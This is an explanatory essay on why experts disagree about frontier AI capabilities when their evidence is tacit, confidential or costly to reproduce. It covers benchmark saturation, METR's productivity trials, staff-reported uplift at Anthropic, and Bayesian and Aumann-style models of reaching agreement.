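# Expert disagreement about frontier AI capabilities when the evidence cannot be shared

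## What makes evidence about AI capabilities impressionistic or unshareable?

Experts on artificial intelligence (AI) disagree widely about what the most advanced systems can do now and what they will do within a few years. Discussion often fails to resolve these disagreements because the experts rely partly on evidence they cannot share, such as months of work with a model, a sense of where it fails, or test results that an employer keeps secret. Philosophers study such cases as disagreement between peers, economists have proved theorems about when rational people can "agree to disagree", and statisticians have devised formulas for combining several people's probabilities into one.

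In a hypothetical case, a researcher at an AI company and a university professor disagree about how likely it is that, by the end of 2028, an AI system will train a successor at least as capable as itself, with no human doing any of the research. The researcher puts the probability at 60% and the professor puts it at 11%, though each thinks the other is honest and competent. She has worked every day for months with a model that her company has not released, and she has seen internal results that her contract forbids her to describe. He has spent the same months giving research problems to public models, and has watched them go wrong in ways that he finds telling but cannot summarize in a list.

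Her figure has a real counterpart. In *Import AI 455*, Clark (2026) put the probability of AI research and development without human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60% or more. Although Jack Clark is a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, he bases the forecast mainly on public information, so a critic can examine most of the grounds one by one, which the invented researcher's evidence does not allow.

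### Where benchmarks run out

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A capability is something a model can do, given certain tools, instructions and computing power. Researchers compare capabilities using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring rule. Benchmarks seem like a natural alternative to private impressions because everyone can see the same score.

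Benchmarks become less informative, however, as they saturate. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer reliably separate the best models and those models are close to its observed ceiling. They divide the gap between the best and fifth-best models by the gap's expected statistical error to get *R*, then calculate a saturation index, exp(−*R*²), which runs from 0 to 1. A gap half the size of the error gives 0.78, which they count as high saturation, while a gap twice the error gives 0.02. Nearly half of the 60 language benchmarks they examined showed saturation. A well-known example is MMLU, a test of general knowledge from 2020. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) notes that about 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly cannot score much above 93%.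 Frontier models since 2024 have all scored between 88% and 93%, and a difference of a point or two in that range may be noise.

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, built a measure meant to last longer. Its staff time skilled people on each task, then estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, which they call the model's "time horizon". This measure saturates too, because once a model solves the hardest tasks, the tasks no longer set an upper limit on the estimate. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, METR's confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved the central estimate to 8 hours or to 20. METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and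 colleagues, 2026) still describes the capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

A benchmark can miss what the two experts are arguing about even when models score well below the maximum. Most benchmarks consist of well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that a program can check. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of ways its earlier tasks differed from real work: all are scored by software, none involves other agents, and few penalize mistakes or require careful use of a limited resource. How much these differences matter is disputed. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compared extrapolations from METR's chart with data that Google and OpenAI published about AI use by their own staff. Models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after Naam's adjustments, about sixteen minutes at OpenAI. The extrapolated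 task lengths were 41 and 33 times too long, respectively. Part of that gap arises because METR timed generally skilled programmers, and it estimated that a specialist might be up to ten times faster. Naam calculates that a factor of three or four remains after accounting for this.

Adding open-ended tasks does not get rid of impressions either. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a new task in which models had to design evaluations of AI. METR researchers scored the designs and found none of them useful. This result counts against the view that models will soon take over research, but it rests on expert opinion. When no program can check an answer, people have to judge it, and the score reflects any part of their judgment that they could not spell out.

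So people fall back on trying the model themselves. *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) studies this habit, popularly called "vibe-testing". Of the 51 volunteers recruited through social media, most of them technical people and daily users, 82% had done it and 86% had used a model that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested. This sample is weak evidence about users at large, but it probably resembles the people who argue about AI online. An experiment in the paper is more informative. The researchers had a language model rewrite coding problems to suit an imagined user, and had other models judge the answers from that user's point of view. For an imagined beginner, one model's win rate over a rival rose from 3% on the original problems to 77% on the personalized ones, but only to 6% when the problems were reworded neutrally. Two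 people can therefore test the same pair of models carefully and reach opposite preferences that are each right for their own work.

Evidence about AI capabilities is impressionistic when someone has formed an overall judgement from experience but cannot break it down into observations that another person could weigh separately.

### Tacit, confidential and costly evidence

Evidence can be unshareable because it is tacit. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) wrote that "there are things that we know but cannot tell," such as how to ride a bicycle or swim. A researcher who senses that a model's proof only looks valid has a skill of this kind. But while anyone can see whether a cyclist stays up, a feeling about AI in 2028 cannot be checked until the end of that year.

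Someone with tacit evidence can always state the estimate she drew from it. She can also show examples, such as ten transcripts in which the model did something that impressed her. But she cannot so easily convey her experience of the several hundred other sessions that made those ten stand out. The best she can do is let a colleague work beside her with the same model until he forms his own impression.

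Evidence is confidential when its holder could share it but has promised or decided not to. Anthropic withheld much of the evidence in METR's 2026 assessment of its progress. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a post in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish explained that the material was commercially sensitive and risked giving others a roadmap for going faster. A company in this position can still share its estimate and a summary without the revealing details, but often not the examples. It can also let a few outsiders inspect the evidence if they agree to keep the particulars confidential. Everyone else then has to trust the inspectors, and trust that whoever removed details from the summary did not do so to make the conclusion look stronger. Confidentiality sometimes lapses, as when a company releases a model and outsiders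 can try for themselves what its staff could only hint at.

Finally, evidence may be fully disclosed and still take too much time, money or computing power to reproduce. A researcher who has run a model on real projects for six weeks can publish every prompt and log, but a reader who wants the same grounds for judgement would need another six weeks. Lee estimates that METR would have to pay at least $8,000 to time a human on a single 160-hour task, if it could find a willing programmer. Computing power may be the largest barrier. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reprints a comment in which the forecaster Peter Wildeford put AI companies' advantage in running their own models at something like 10,000 times. Still, this kind of evidence is the easiest to share in part, because its holder can hand over the full record along with the estimate, and a sceptic can choose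 five sessions out of five hundred to repeat.

The researcher in the example faces all of these obstacles. If her company gave the professor a login, secrecy would no longer be an obstacle, but he would still need months of use to develop her feel for the model.

### Different products and different words

Some apparent disagreements arise because the two sides are talking about different things, often different products, rather than because evidence is hidden. The Decoder reports that in April 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described two groups of users who talk past each other: people who judge AI by outdated models, and people who use the newest ones for professional work in programming, mathematics and research. Both groups accurately reported what they saw, since OpenAI's free voice mode fumbled simple questions while its paid Codex model could spend an hour restructuring a whole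 code base. Willison (2026) adds that the voice mode, when asked, gave its knowledge cutoff as April 2024, which indicates that the model was about two years old.

Experts disagree about how large the gap is between free and paid AI products. In Eadicicco's *No one can agree on whether AI is the next big thing*, Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, compared the free versions to an eager but inexperienced intern and the paid ones to a seasoned one. James Landay of Stanford saw no big difference, partly because companies keep moving advanced features into the free tier.

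The gap between public and internal models is harder to close, since most people cannot buy access to internal models. The Indian Express, in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, lists three models that Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026 and used in-house without releasing them. Including such models can change the apparent trend. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace, but that reading doesn't fit once the internal models are included. Experts who disagree about "Claude" should first establish which model they mean, with what tools and on what budget.

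The other common source of confusion is vocabulary, especially the term "AGI" (artificial general intelligence). OpenAI describes it as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", a definition quoted in Hastings-Woodhouse's *Why there's so much disagreement about the timeline for advanced AI*. A person who counts plumbing and nursing as economically valuable work will expect AGI later than one who has office work in mind, even if they agree on what AI will be able to do and when. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, makes the same complaint about "timelines" and asks what event they are meant to predict. Forecasts from the AI Futures Project show how much the answer matters. In November 2026 all its forecasters expected an AI able to take over AI research to arrive in 2027, but their probabilities for an AI able to automate all white-collar work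 before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%.

One way to tell whether two people disagree about a word or about the facts is to replace the disputed word with a description of the event and ask them both again. If their numbers now match, they disagreed about the word. This also works when the difference is subtle. Clark's forecast is about a system that "could plausibly autonomously build its own successor", which is a weaker condition than having built one, and Clark expects the first demonstration to involve a model well behind the frontier. A reader could accept Clark's 60% for such a system and still give 11% to the claim in the example, which requires a finished successor at least as good as the original.

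Plenty of disagreement remains even when nothing about the question is secret or vague. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to predict the best score on a public benchmark of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. The median expert predicted 33%, while a quarter of the superforecasters, people with top records in earlier forecasting tournaments, predicted 60% or more, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of the problems.

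### The example in numbers

The case of the researcher and the professor also passes the test, because they mean the same event by the same words. We can describe the effect of their private evidence using probability. A person's credence in a claim is their degree of belief in it, stated as a probability. Their credence before seeing a piece of evidence is the prior, and their credence after seeing it is the posterior. Suppose that before their months of work, the researcher and the professor had read the same public material and both had a prior of 20%.

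The arithmetic is easiest in odds, which are the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A credence of 20% means odds of 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. Evidence then enters as a likelihood ratio: how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Say that the researcher would have had a 30% chance of months like hers in a world where the claim is true, and a 5% chance in a world where it is false. Her likelihood ratio is 30/5, or 6. The professor's failures had a 20% chance if the claim is true and a 40% chance if it is false, which gives him a ratio of 1/2. Bayes' rule in this form is a single multiplication:

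posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

To turn odds back into a probability, divide them by one plus themselves. Her odds of 1.5, for instance, become 1.5/2.5, or 60%.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds | Credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public material only | – | 1/4 | 20% |
| Plus the researcher's | 6 | 1/4 × 6 = 3/2 | 60% |
| Plus the professor's | 1/2 | 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8 | 11% |
| Plus both | 6 × 1/2 = 3 | 1/4 × 3 = 3/4 | 43% |

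The last row shows what a single person holding all the evidence should believe, provided the two bodies of evidence are independent given the truth. This means that once we know whether the claim is true, learning what the professor saw would not help us predict what the researcher saw. If the same flawed demonstration had swayed both of them, for example, the condition would fail, and multiplying their ratios would count that demonstration twice.

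The researcher reached 60% and the professor 11% by correctly applying Bayes' rule, each to the half of the private evidence they had seen. They can't share that evidence, but they can share their estimates. Whether that is enough depends on what the listener knows about the speaker's starting point. If the professor knows that the researcher began at 20%, he can divide her odds of 3/2 by 1/4, recover the likelihood ratio of 6, and move from 11% to 43% without seeing her transcripts. If she had begun at 50%, her 60% would reflect a likelihood ratio of only 1.5, and he should move to no more than 16%.

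## How reliable are experts' impressions of AI systems?

The calculation for the researcher and the professor assumed that each had interpreted their own evidence correctly. The researcher's likelihood ratio of 6 came from months of impressions, and if people who work with AI all day tend to overrate it, the true ratio is lower. She may not be able to tell, because a mistaken impression can feel the same as an accurate one.

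### When intuition deserves trust

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career on experiments in which expert intuition failed, while Gary Klein studied fire commanders and other professionals in whom it worked. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they set out to map their disagreement and were surprised to find that they mostly agreed. Both accept Herbert Simon's account of skilled intuition as recognition, in which an expert notices a cue and uses it to recall the answer from memory. Such intuition can work only if the environment is regular enough for cues to predict outcomes and the expert has had the chance to learn those cues from good feedback.

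Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could detect a life-threatening infection before the blood test came back positive, though at first they could not say how. Interviewers later drew out the cues, several of which had not appeared in the medical literature. Long-range political forecasters don't meet the conditions, and Philip Tetlock found that experts did no better at such forecasts than untrained newspaper readers. Feedback can also mislead. One early 20th-century physician checked his hunches about which patients would develop typhoid by feeling their tongues. He did not wash his hands between patients, so he infected them and his hunches appeared to be correct.

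An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether their intuition is reliable. Kahneman and Klein point out that confidence often depends on how consistent the evidence is rather than how good it is, so flimsy, repetitive evidence makes people overconfident. Two hundred sessions with one model on one kind of project could easily have this effect.

Work with AI meets the two conditions for some judgements but not for others. A programmer who asks a model for code often learns within minutes whether it runs, and she may do this hundreds of times a month. She should therefore be good at predicting which requests the model will get wrong, at least until the next model arrives. But she gets almost no feedback on how much time the model saves her, because she does each task only once, either with AI or without it. A forecast about 2028 is harder still, because it concerns systems nobody has used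 and she will wait two years for the result.

Kahneman and Klein call such a mixture "fractionated expertise" and believe it is the norm among professionals. An auditor who is good with accounts receivable may be bad at spotting fraud. Likewise, the professor in the example could be excellent at judging whether a model's proof is valid but have no special skill at predicting when AI will do research alone.

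### The developers who felt faster

To supply the comparison the programmer lacks, researchers can randomly choose which tasks she does with AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes such a trial, which METR ran with 16 developers. All of them regularly contributed to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read, and they had worked on their own project for an average of five years.

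Each developer listed real tasks from the project, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with AI and without it. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none, and they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They defined the tasks before the coin flip, so using AI to write longer code or split one job into several could not make them look more productive. They completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average, and METR paid them $150 an hour.

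| | Time with AI, for a task that takes 100 minutes without it |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 76 minutes |
| Developers' belief after the study | 80 minutes |
| Measured result | 119 minutes |

The confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%, so its size is uncertain, but even a 2% slowdown is far from the 20% time saving the developers believed they had achieved. The outside experts whom METR asked to predict the result were further off, with the 34 economists expecting a saving of 39% and the 54 machine-learning specialists expecting 38%.

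The trial by Becker and colleagues is now dated as evidence about AI, because its models are from early 2025. They also chose a setting in which AI had little to add, since the developers knew their code intimately and the average project had more than a million lines. The trial is still good evidence about how people judge these tools, because the developers had just spent many hours using them and still got the direction of the effect on their speed wrong. Some told METR that working with AI took less effort, which may be part of the explanation, since people can easily mistake less effort for less time. Screen recordings also showed them spending less time writing code and more time prompting the AI, waiting for it and reviewing what it produced.

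METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. The returning developers took 18% less time when they could use AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. In February, METR (2026) explained why it did not trust these figures.

Some developers declined to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. They were probably the people who expected the most from it, so their absence makes the measured speed-up too small. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part told METR that they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, and one avoided jobs that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours alone. This also makes the speed-up look too small. METR had meanwhile cut the pay to $50 an hour,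 which gave people less reason to put up with working without AI and so probably strengthened both effects. Some developers also never completed tasks that were randomly assigned to be done without AI. If they abandoned the slowest ones, the completed tasks make unaided work look faster than it was, which again understates the benefit of AI.

It is less clear which way timing problems bias the results. Developers increasingly used agents, AI systems that carry out a task on their own, and did unrelated work while an agent was running. Counting the whole wait as working time makes AI look too slow, while counting only the minutes of attention makes it look too fast, because it leaves out the time lost switching between tasks. Some developers also chose different kinds of tasks when they had agents, or delivered work of a different quality, so the hours saved could overstate or understate the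 value gained.

METR concluded that AI had probably begun to speed these developers up and that its raw estimates were likely a lower bound on the benefit, but that the data were very weak evidence of how large it was. The developers' refusals to work without AI are some evidence that it helps, since people rarely mind giving up a useless tool. But a refusal shows what a developer expects or enjoys, and many developers in the first trial kept using Cursor even though AI had slowed them down.

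### Twelvefold productivity at Anthropic

Uplift measures how much faster or better people work with an AI system than without it. When a company has not released a model, outsiders mostly have to rely on what its staff report. Anthropic has published staff-reported uplift figures in its system cards, which describe a model's abilities and risks. According to a LessWrong post by wunan, one card reported a median uplift of twofold and a mean above threefold among heavy users. In April 2026, the card for Claude Mythos Preview reported an uplift of about fourfold.

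METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) contained the largest estimate of productivity gains, based on interviews with staff and informal Slack polls. According to The Indian Express, employees who used the best internal model estimated, on average, that they were around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, double the figure staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

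METR regarded the polls as very weak evidence. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives two reasons: the employees had put little effort into their answers, and a gain for individuals is not the same as a speedup for the whole company. People can also misjudge whether AI saves them time at all, as METR's 2025 trial showed. A more formal survey would not necessarily fix these problems. In May, METR (2026) had criticized an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size and the coarseness and framing of its questions, and noted that it is hard to get calibrated answers to such questions.

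Outsiders' estimates were much lower. In *My picture of the present in AI*, written just before the Mythos announcement, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, estimated that AI was speeding up research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic by about 1.6 times. But sceptics can also underestimate the effect. Zvi notes that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, whereas Anthropic reported a figure of 1.5 or more in its card for Opus 5.5, and METR then estimated a roughly twofold speed-up in overall progress. Someone who had ignored the staff's enthusiasm would have been further from METR's estimate than someone who had only partly discounted it.

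### From one person's uplift to a company's progress

Even if a programmer is right that AI makes her 12 times as productive, her company's models could still be improving at much less than 12 times the old rate, for reasons unrelated to bias.

An expert who reports a large gain in productivity may be counting work that she would not have done without AI. If she used to produce one analysis a week and now produces twelve, she is twelve times as productive by that count. But if the eleven extra analyses are together worth only as much as two of the old kind, the value of her work has tripled. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt's response to the Mythos card, therefore distinguishes several meanings of uplift. "Current work acceleration" compares the time last week's work would take with and without AI. "Serial labor acceleration",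 a more demanding measure, is how many times faster a company's employees would have to do everything, including meetings and thinking, to be equally productive without AI.

She also does more than write code. If coding takes up half of her 40-hour week, making it 12 times faster cuts those 20 hours to 1 hour and 40 minutes. If the other 20 hours stay the same, she finishes the week's work in 21 hours and 40 minutes, which is about 1.85 times as fast. Even instantaneous coding would only double her speed, unless she used the freed time for something useful.

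Research also needs computing power for experiments, and faster employees do not bring more of it. Greenblatt's rough formula for this is

speed of AI research = (serial labor acceleration)^0.55 × (increase in computing power)^0.45

With the same computing power as before, a fourfold acceleration of labour makes research about 2.15 times as fast.

Research is only one source of better models. Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and one third to larger training runs, so a genuine fourfold uplift raises the overall rate of progress to 2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3, or about 1.75 times the old rate. This result depends on the exponents, which are guesses. With labour exponents of 0.3 or 0.7, which Greenblatt also finds somewhat plausible, the rate would be 1.3 or 2.1 times the old one.

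The Mythos card is hard to reconcile with this conversion. On Greenblatt's numbers, progress would double if labour accelerated about 5.3-fold. Anthropic estimated that a doubling would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed, or about 40-fold if that uplift was fourfold. Either the company has a very different model of research, or its fourfold figure did not measure serial labour acceleration. Greenblatt suspects that the survey mostly captured "vibes" and guessed that the acceleration was about 1.55-fold. If Greenblatt came to believe it was truly fourfold, the expected wait for an automated coder would drop from four years to about 1.3.

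### Counting code instead of asking people

Thomas Kwa of METR looked for evidence of uplift that did not depend on self-reports. Anthropic had stated that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day into the company's shared code base in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) argues that this implies an uplift of more than twofold for the average researcher, though others at METR disagree.

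Kwa treats a researcher's output as the product of two inputs, code and everything else, in what economists call a Cobb-Douglas function:

output = code^*β* × other work^(1−*β*)

Here *β* is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI, which Kwa sets at one half. If researchers write *M* times as much code and other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of *M*^*β*. For *M* = 8, this is √8, or about 2.83.

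Eight times as much code may be nearly useless if ideas are the bottleneck. Kwa addresses this objection with a more general formula, in which a parameter *σ* measures how easily code can replace other work. The lower *σ* is, the less extra code helps without more of the other work.

| Substitutability *σ* | Implied speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher's uplift |
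|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift hardly changes from row to row because researchers shift their time to wherever it is most valuable. If ideas are the bottleneck, researchers spend less time coding, so producing eight times as much code requires a very large speed-up per hour, which frees many hours for ideas. If code can substitute for ideas, they code nearly all day, and a modest speed-up per hour is enough to explain the same output. When AI speeds up routine code more than critical code, Kwa's estimate falls, but only to between 2.33 and 2.66.

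The calculation is more sensitive to its other assumptions. The share *β* is based on what people said seemed reasonable, and if researchers had spent a third of their time coding instead of half, the simple formula would give exactly 2. AI may also write more lines to do the same job. Among ten developers in the 2025 trial, tasks done with AI took between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines. Dividing the eightfold rise by a middle value of 1.83 leaves 4.4, which lowers Kwa's uplift to between 1.84 and 2.08.

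Some of the new code may also be barely useful. Kwa's colleagues at METR have generated an interactive chart of a project's dependencies and redone all of a project's statistics for a single sanity check, neither of which they would have bothered to do by hand. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and half of what remains is worthless, the eightfold rise in output per person shrinks to about 2.7-fold, and the estimated uplift falls from 2.83 to 1.6. Kwa considers this combination unlikely, partly because much of the rise came after AI was already writing most of the code. Anthropic's output per person went from 2.5 times the old level to 5.8 and then 8 times in that period, so added wordiness probably explains little of the later rise. Kwa also notes that the 2.83 figure omits any speed-up on the rest of the job, and that a speed-up of 1.3 times there would raise it to 3.22. Kwa's central estimate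 of the uplift is about 2.5.

The weakest assumption is probably that researchers divide their time in the way that gets the most research done. Kwa admits that this is "somewhat dubious", since people may write more code because coding with AI is fun. Researchers also decide how long to spend coding partly by how productive it feels, and the 2025 trial found that this feeling could be wrong. Counting code therefore still relies partly on researchers' impressions, even though nobody asks them for a number.

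The result fits Anthropic's April statement that AI had fallen "well short" of doubling the company's overall pace, since under Greenblatt's formula an uplift of 2.83 speeds up research by a factor of about 1.77. Anthropic's McCandlish was vaguer in the November post that ETV Bharat reproduces, writing that AI was speeding up the company's research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much."

### Bias and noise

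Self-reports of this kind can be wrong because of bias, which shifts many people's judgements in the same direction, or noise, which scatters them. Averaging a thousand employees' answers removes most of the noise if it is independent from one employee to the next, but does not reduce a shared bias.

Noise can reduce experts' accuracy more than one might expect. Kahneman and Klein describe a study in which Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians diagnose patients as psychotic or neurotic from personality tests. Goldberg fitted a formula to each clinician's own diagnoses, and the formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician. The formula copied the weights the clinician gave to the test scores, including mistaken ones, so its advantage must have come from applying them consistently.

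Biased impressions can still contain useful information. Becker and colleagues found that developers' forecasts of how long tasks would take correlated with the actual times at 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without it. The developers could therefore tell roughly which tasks would take longer, even though they misjudged how AI would affect the time. These correlations do not show that they could tell which tasks AI would help with most. On average, they believed that a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI had taken 80 minutes with it, when it had taken 119. They overstated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5, and anyone who knew that factor could have corrected the average.

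Anthropic's twelvefold figure can't be reliably corrected to eightfold by dividing it by 1.5, because the trial measured other people with older tools and the Slack polls may not have measured the same thing. The change between polls is probably more informative than the level, because a comparison over time requires less knowledge of the bias. If the staff overstated their uplift by the same factor in both polls, the doubling between Mythos 5 and the later model is real, whatever that factor was. That is a strong assumption, since the answers were careless and different people may have replied to each poll.

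The same reasoning applies to the researcher's 60%. Suppose the professor learns that people with early access to a model are easily impressed, so that months like hers had a 15% chance, not the 5% she assumed, if the claim about 2028 is false. Her likelihood ratio falls from 6 (30/5) to 2 (30/15). Multiplying his odds of 1/8 by 2 still raises his probability from 11% to 20%, compared with 43% if he had accepted her 5%. He would have no reason to change his estimate only if such months were equally likely whether or not the claim is true.

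## Can rational experts agree to disagree?

The professor in the example moved towards the researcher's estimate because he could infer something from it about months he had not seen. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) that such inferences, taken to their end, leave no disagreement. If two people start from the same prior, and their posteriors for a claim are common knowledge, those posteriors must be equal. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's posterior, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

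### The theorem and its proof

The proof starts from a list of everything the two people might have seen. In the example, we can imagine 1,000 equally likely worlds, or "states". The claim about 2028 is true in 200 of them, which gives the shared prior of 20%. The researcher's months either impress her or don't, and the professor either sees telling failures or doesn't. With the likelihoods from the original example, the worlds divide like this:

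| What the two experts saw | Claim true | Claim false | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| She was impressed, he saw failures | 12 | 16 | 43% |
| She was impressed, he saw no failures | 48 | 24 | 67% |
| She was not impressed, he saw failures | 28 | 304 | 8% |
| She was not impressed, he saw no failures | 112 | 456 | 20% |

The researcher knows whether she was impressed, but not what the professor saw. Her information divides the worlds into two groups, and she knows only which group contains the actual world. This division is called an information partition, and each group is a cell. She will say the claim is 60% likely if she was impressed (it is true in 60 of those 100 worlds) and 16% if she was not (140 of 900). The professor's partition divides the same worlds by whether he saw failures, so he will say 11% if he did (40 of 360) and 25% if he did not (160 of 640).

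In general, let Ω be a finite set of states, π the common prior and *A* the event in question. If *P*(ω) is the researcher's cell in state ω, her posterior there is

π(*A* ∩ *P*(ω)) / π(*P*(ω))

and the professor's posterior is the same fraction with his cell, *Q*(ω), in place of hers.

An event is common knowledge if it holds in every world in a set *M*. This set contains the actual world and every world that either person cannot rule out. It also includes every world that either of them could not rule out if they were in one of those, and so on until there are no more to add. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Common Knowledge* proves that this definition is equivalent to the endless chain of "she knows that he knows". Before the two experts speak, *M* contains all 1,000 worlds. Her estimate of 60% is not common knowledge, because in some of those worlds she would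 say 16%.

Now suppose that it is common knowledge that her posterior is *a* and his is *b*. The set *M* consists of whole cells of her partition, *P*₁, *P*₂ and so on, and her posterior is *a* in every one of them:

π(*A* ∩ *Pᵢ*) = *a* × π(*Pᵢ*)

Adding these equations over all her cells in *M* gives

π(*A* ∩ *M*) = *a* × π(*M*)

So *a* is the probability of *A* given *M*. *M* also consists of whole cells of the professor's partition, so by the same addition, *b* is also the probability of *A* given *M*. Therefore *a* = *b*.

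The same argument works with counting. Suppose *M* contains 1,000 equally likely worlds. If she says 60% in all of them, the claim must be true in 600, and if he says 11% in all of them, it must be true in 110. These counts cannot both be right.

The theorem doesn't require anyone to reveal evidence. In *The Complexity of Agreement*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson points out that it holds even if neither person has any idea what sort of evidence the other has, because the sort of evidence can itself vary between possible states of the world. This is encouraging for experts bound by secrecy, since they can nearly always exchange numerical estimates.

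### Announcing estimates in turn

Aumann's theorem describes people whose estimates are already common knowledge. *We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) shows how estimates can become common knowledge. One person announces a posterior, the other updates on it and announces a new one, and they continue in turn. After each announcement, the listener rules out every world in which the speaker would have announced a different estimate.

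The researcher goes first and says 60%. The professor knows that she would have said 16% if she had been unimpressed, so he rules out the 332 worlds in which he saw failures and she was unimpressed. The claim is true in 12 of the remaining 28 worlds, so he says 43%. He would have said 67% if he had seen no failures, so she can now rule out the 72 worlds in which he saw none. She is left with the same 28 worlds and also says 43%. Further announcements change nothing, and both now give the figure that one person with both bodies of evidence would give.

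The process must end because each announcement either divides some cell more finely or gives the listener no new information, and a finite set of worlds allows only finitely many divisions. Once neither person can learn anything from another announcement, their estimates are common knowledge and, by Aumann's theorem, equal.

Reaching agreement may take a long time, though. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis constructed cases in which two people repeat the same conflicting estimates for any number of rounds and then suddenly agree. Repeating an estimate can reveal information, because someone who sticks to 25% shows that they saw nothing that would have made them certain. In an example from *Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023), two people each say 25% twice, and then both jump to 75%. The first 25% reveals nothing, but each of the next three rules out some possibilities, until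 one speaker has enough information to change their estimate.

The 2023 paper proves more generally that any finite series of estimates, however erratic, could be the beginning of a perfectly rational exchange, provided that whenever one person claims certainty, the other immediately agrees. Someone who has only a transcript therefore cannot conclude that two AI experts are irrational because they stayed at 60% and 11% for an hour. But the proof constructs a set of possible observations to fit each transcript, and it gives no reason to think that real stand-offs usually have such an explanation.

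### Agreement that leaves information unused

Two people who agree may still know less than if they had pooled their evidence. Suppose someone tosses two fair coins, shows one to each person, and asks whether the coins match. Whatever a person sees, the other coin has an even chance of matching it, so both say 50%. Their estimates are equal and common knowledge, but repeating them teaches neither person anything, because each knew in advance what the other would say. Either could settle the question for the other by saying what their own coin shows.

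The problem disappears if each coin lands heads 51% of the time. A person who sees heads then says 51% and a person who sees tails says 49%, so the announcement reveals the coin and the listener knows the answer. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that cases like the fair coins are rare, in that randomly chosen probabilities have no chance of hitting the exact balance that hides the evidence. *We Can't Disagree Forever*, a LessWrong review that shares their paper's title, shows the same thing with two dice, where sides with probabilities between 16.4% and 17.0% are uneven enough to reveal each roll.

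This is less reassuring for people than for ideal reasoners. Forecasters who round to the nearest five percentage points would report both 49% and 51% as 50%, and the information would be lost again. AI experts may also hold evidence that matters mainly in combination. One might know which research tasks an unreleased model fails at, and another might know which tasks are essential to a company. Neither fact alone might change its holder's estimate much, but together they could show whether the model can replace the researchers.

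### How many messages agreement takes

Perhaps honest people fail to agree simply because the conversation would take too long. Aaronson suspected this at first, then proved that it is wrong for ideal reasoners who will settle for approximate agreement. Let *ε* be the largest gap between their estimates that they will tolerate, and *δ* the probability, judged from their common prior, that the gap will be larger than that. Two people who take turns announcing their estimates need at most

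1 / (*δε*²)

messages. To come within 25 percentage points of each other with a probability of at least 75%, they need no more than 64. To come within 10 points with a probability of at least 90%, they need no more than 1,000. The bound does not depend on how much evidence they have, so six months of private sessions call for no more messages than six minutes.

The proof tracks the square of a person's estimate, averaged over all states. This average tends to rise as people learn, because better information pushes estimates towards 0 or 1, but it can never exceed 1. When the professor hears the researcher's estimate and updates, his average square exceeds hers by the average squared gap between her estimate and his new one. Each message adds more than *δε*² as long as the gap is larger than *ε* with a probability of at least *δ*, so this can continue for at most 1/(*δε*²) messages.

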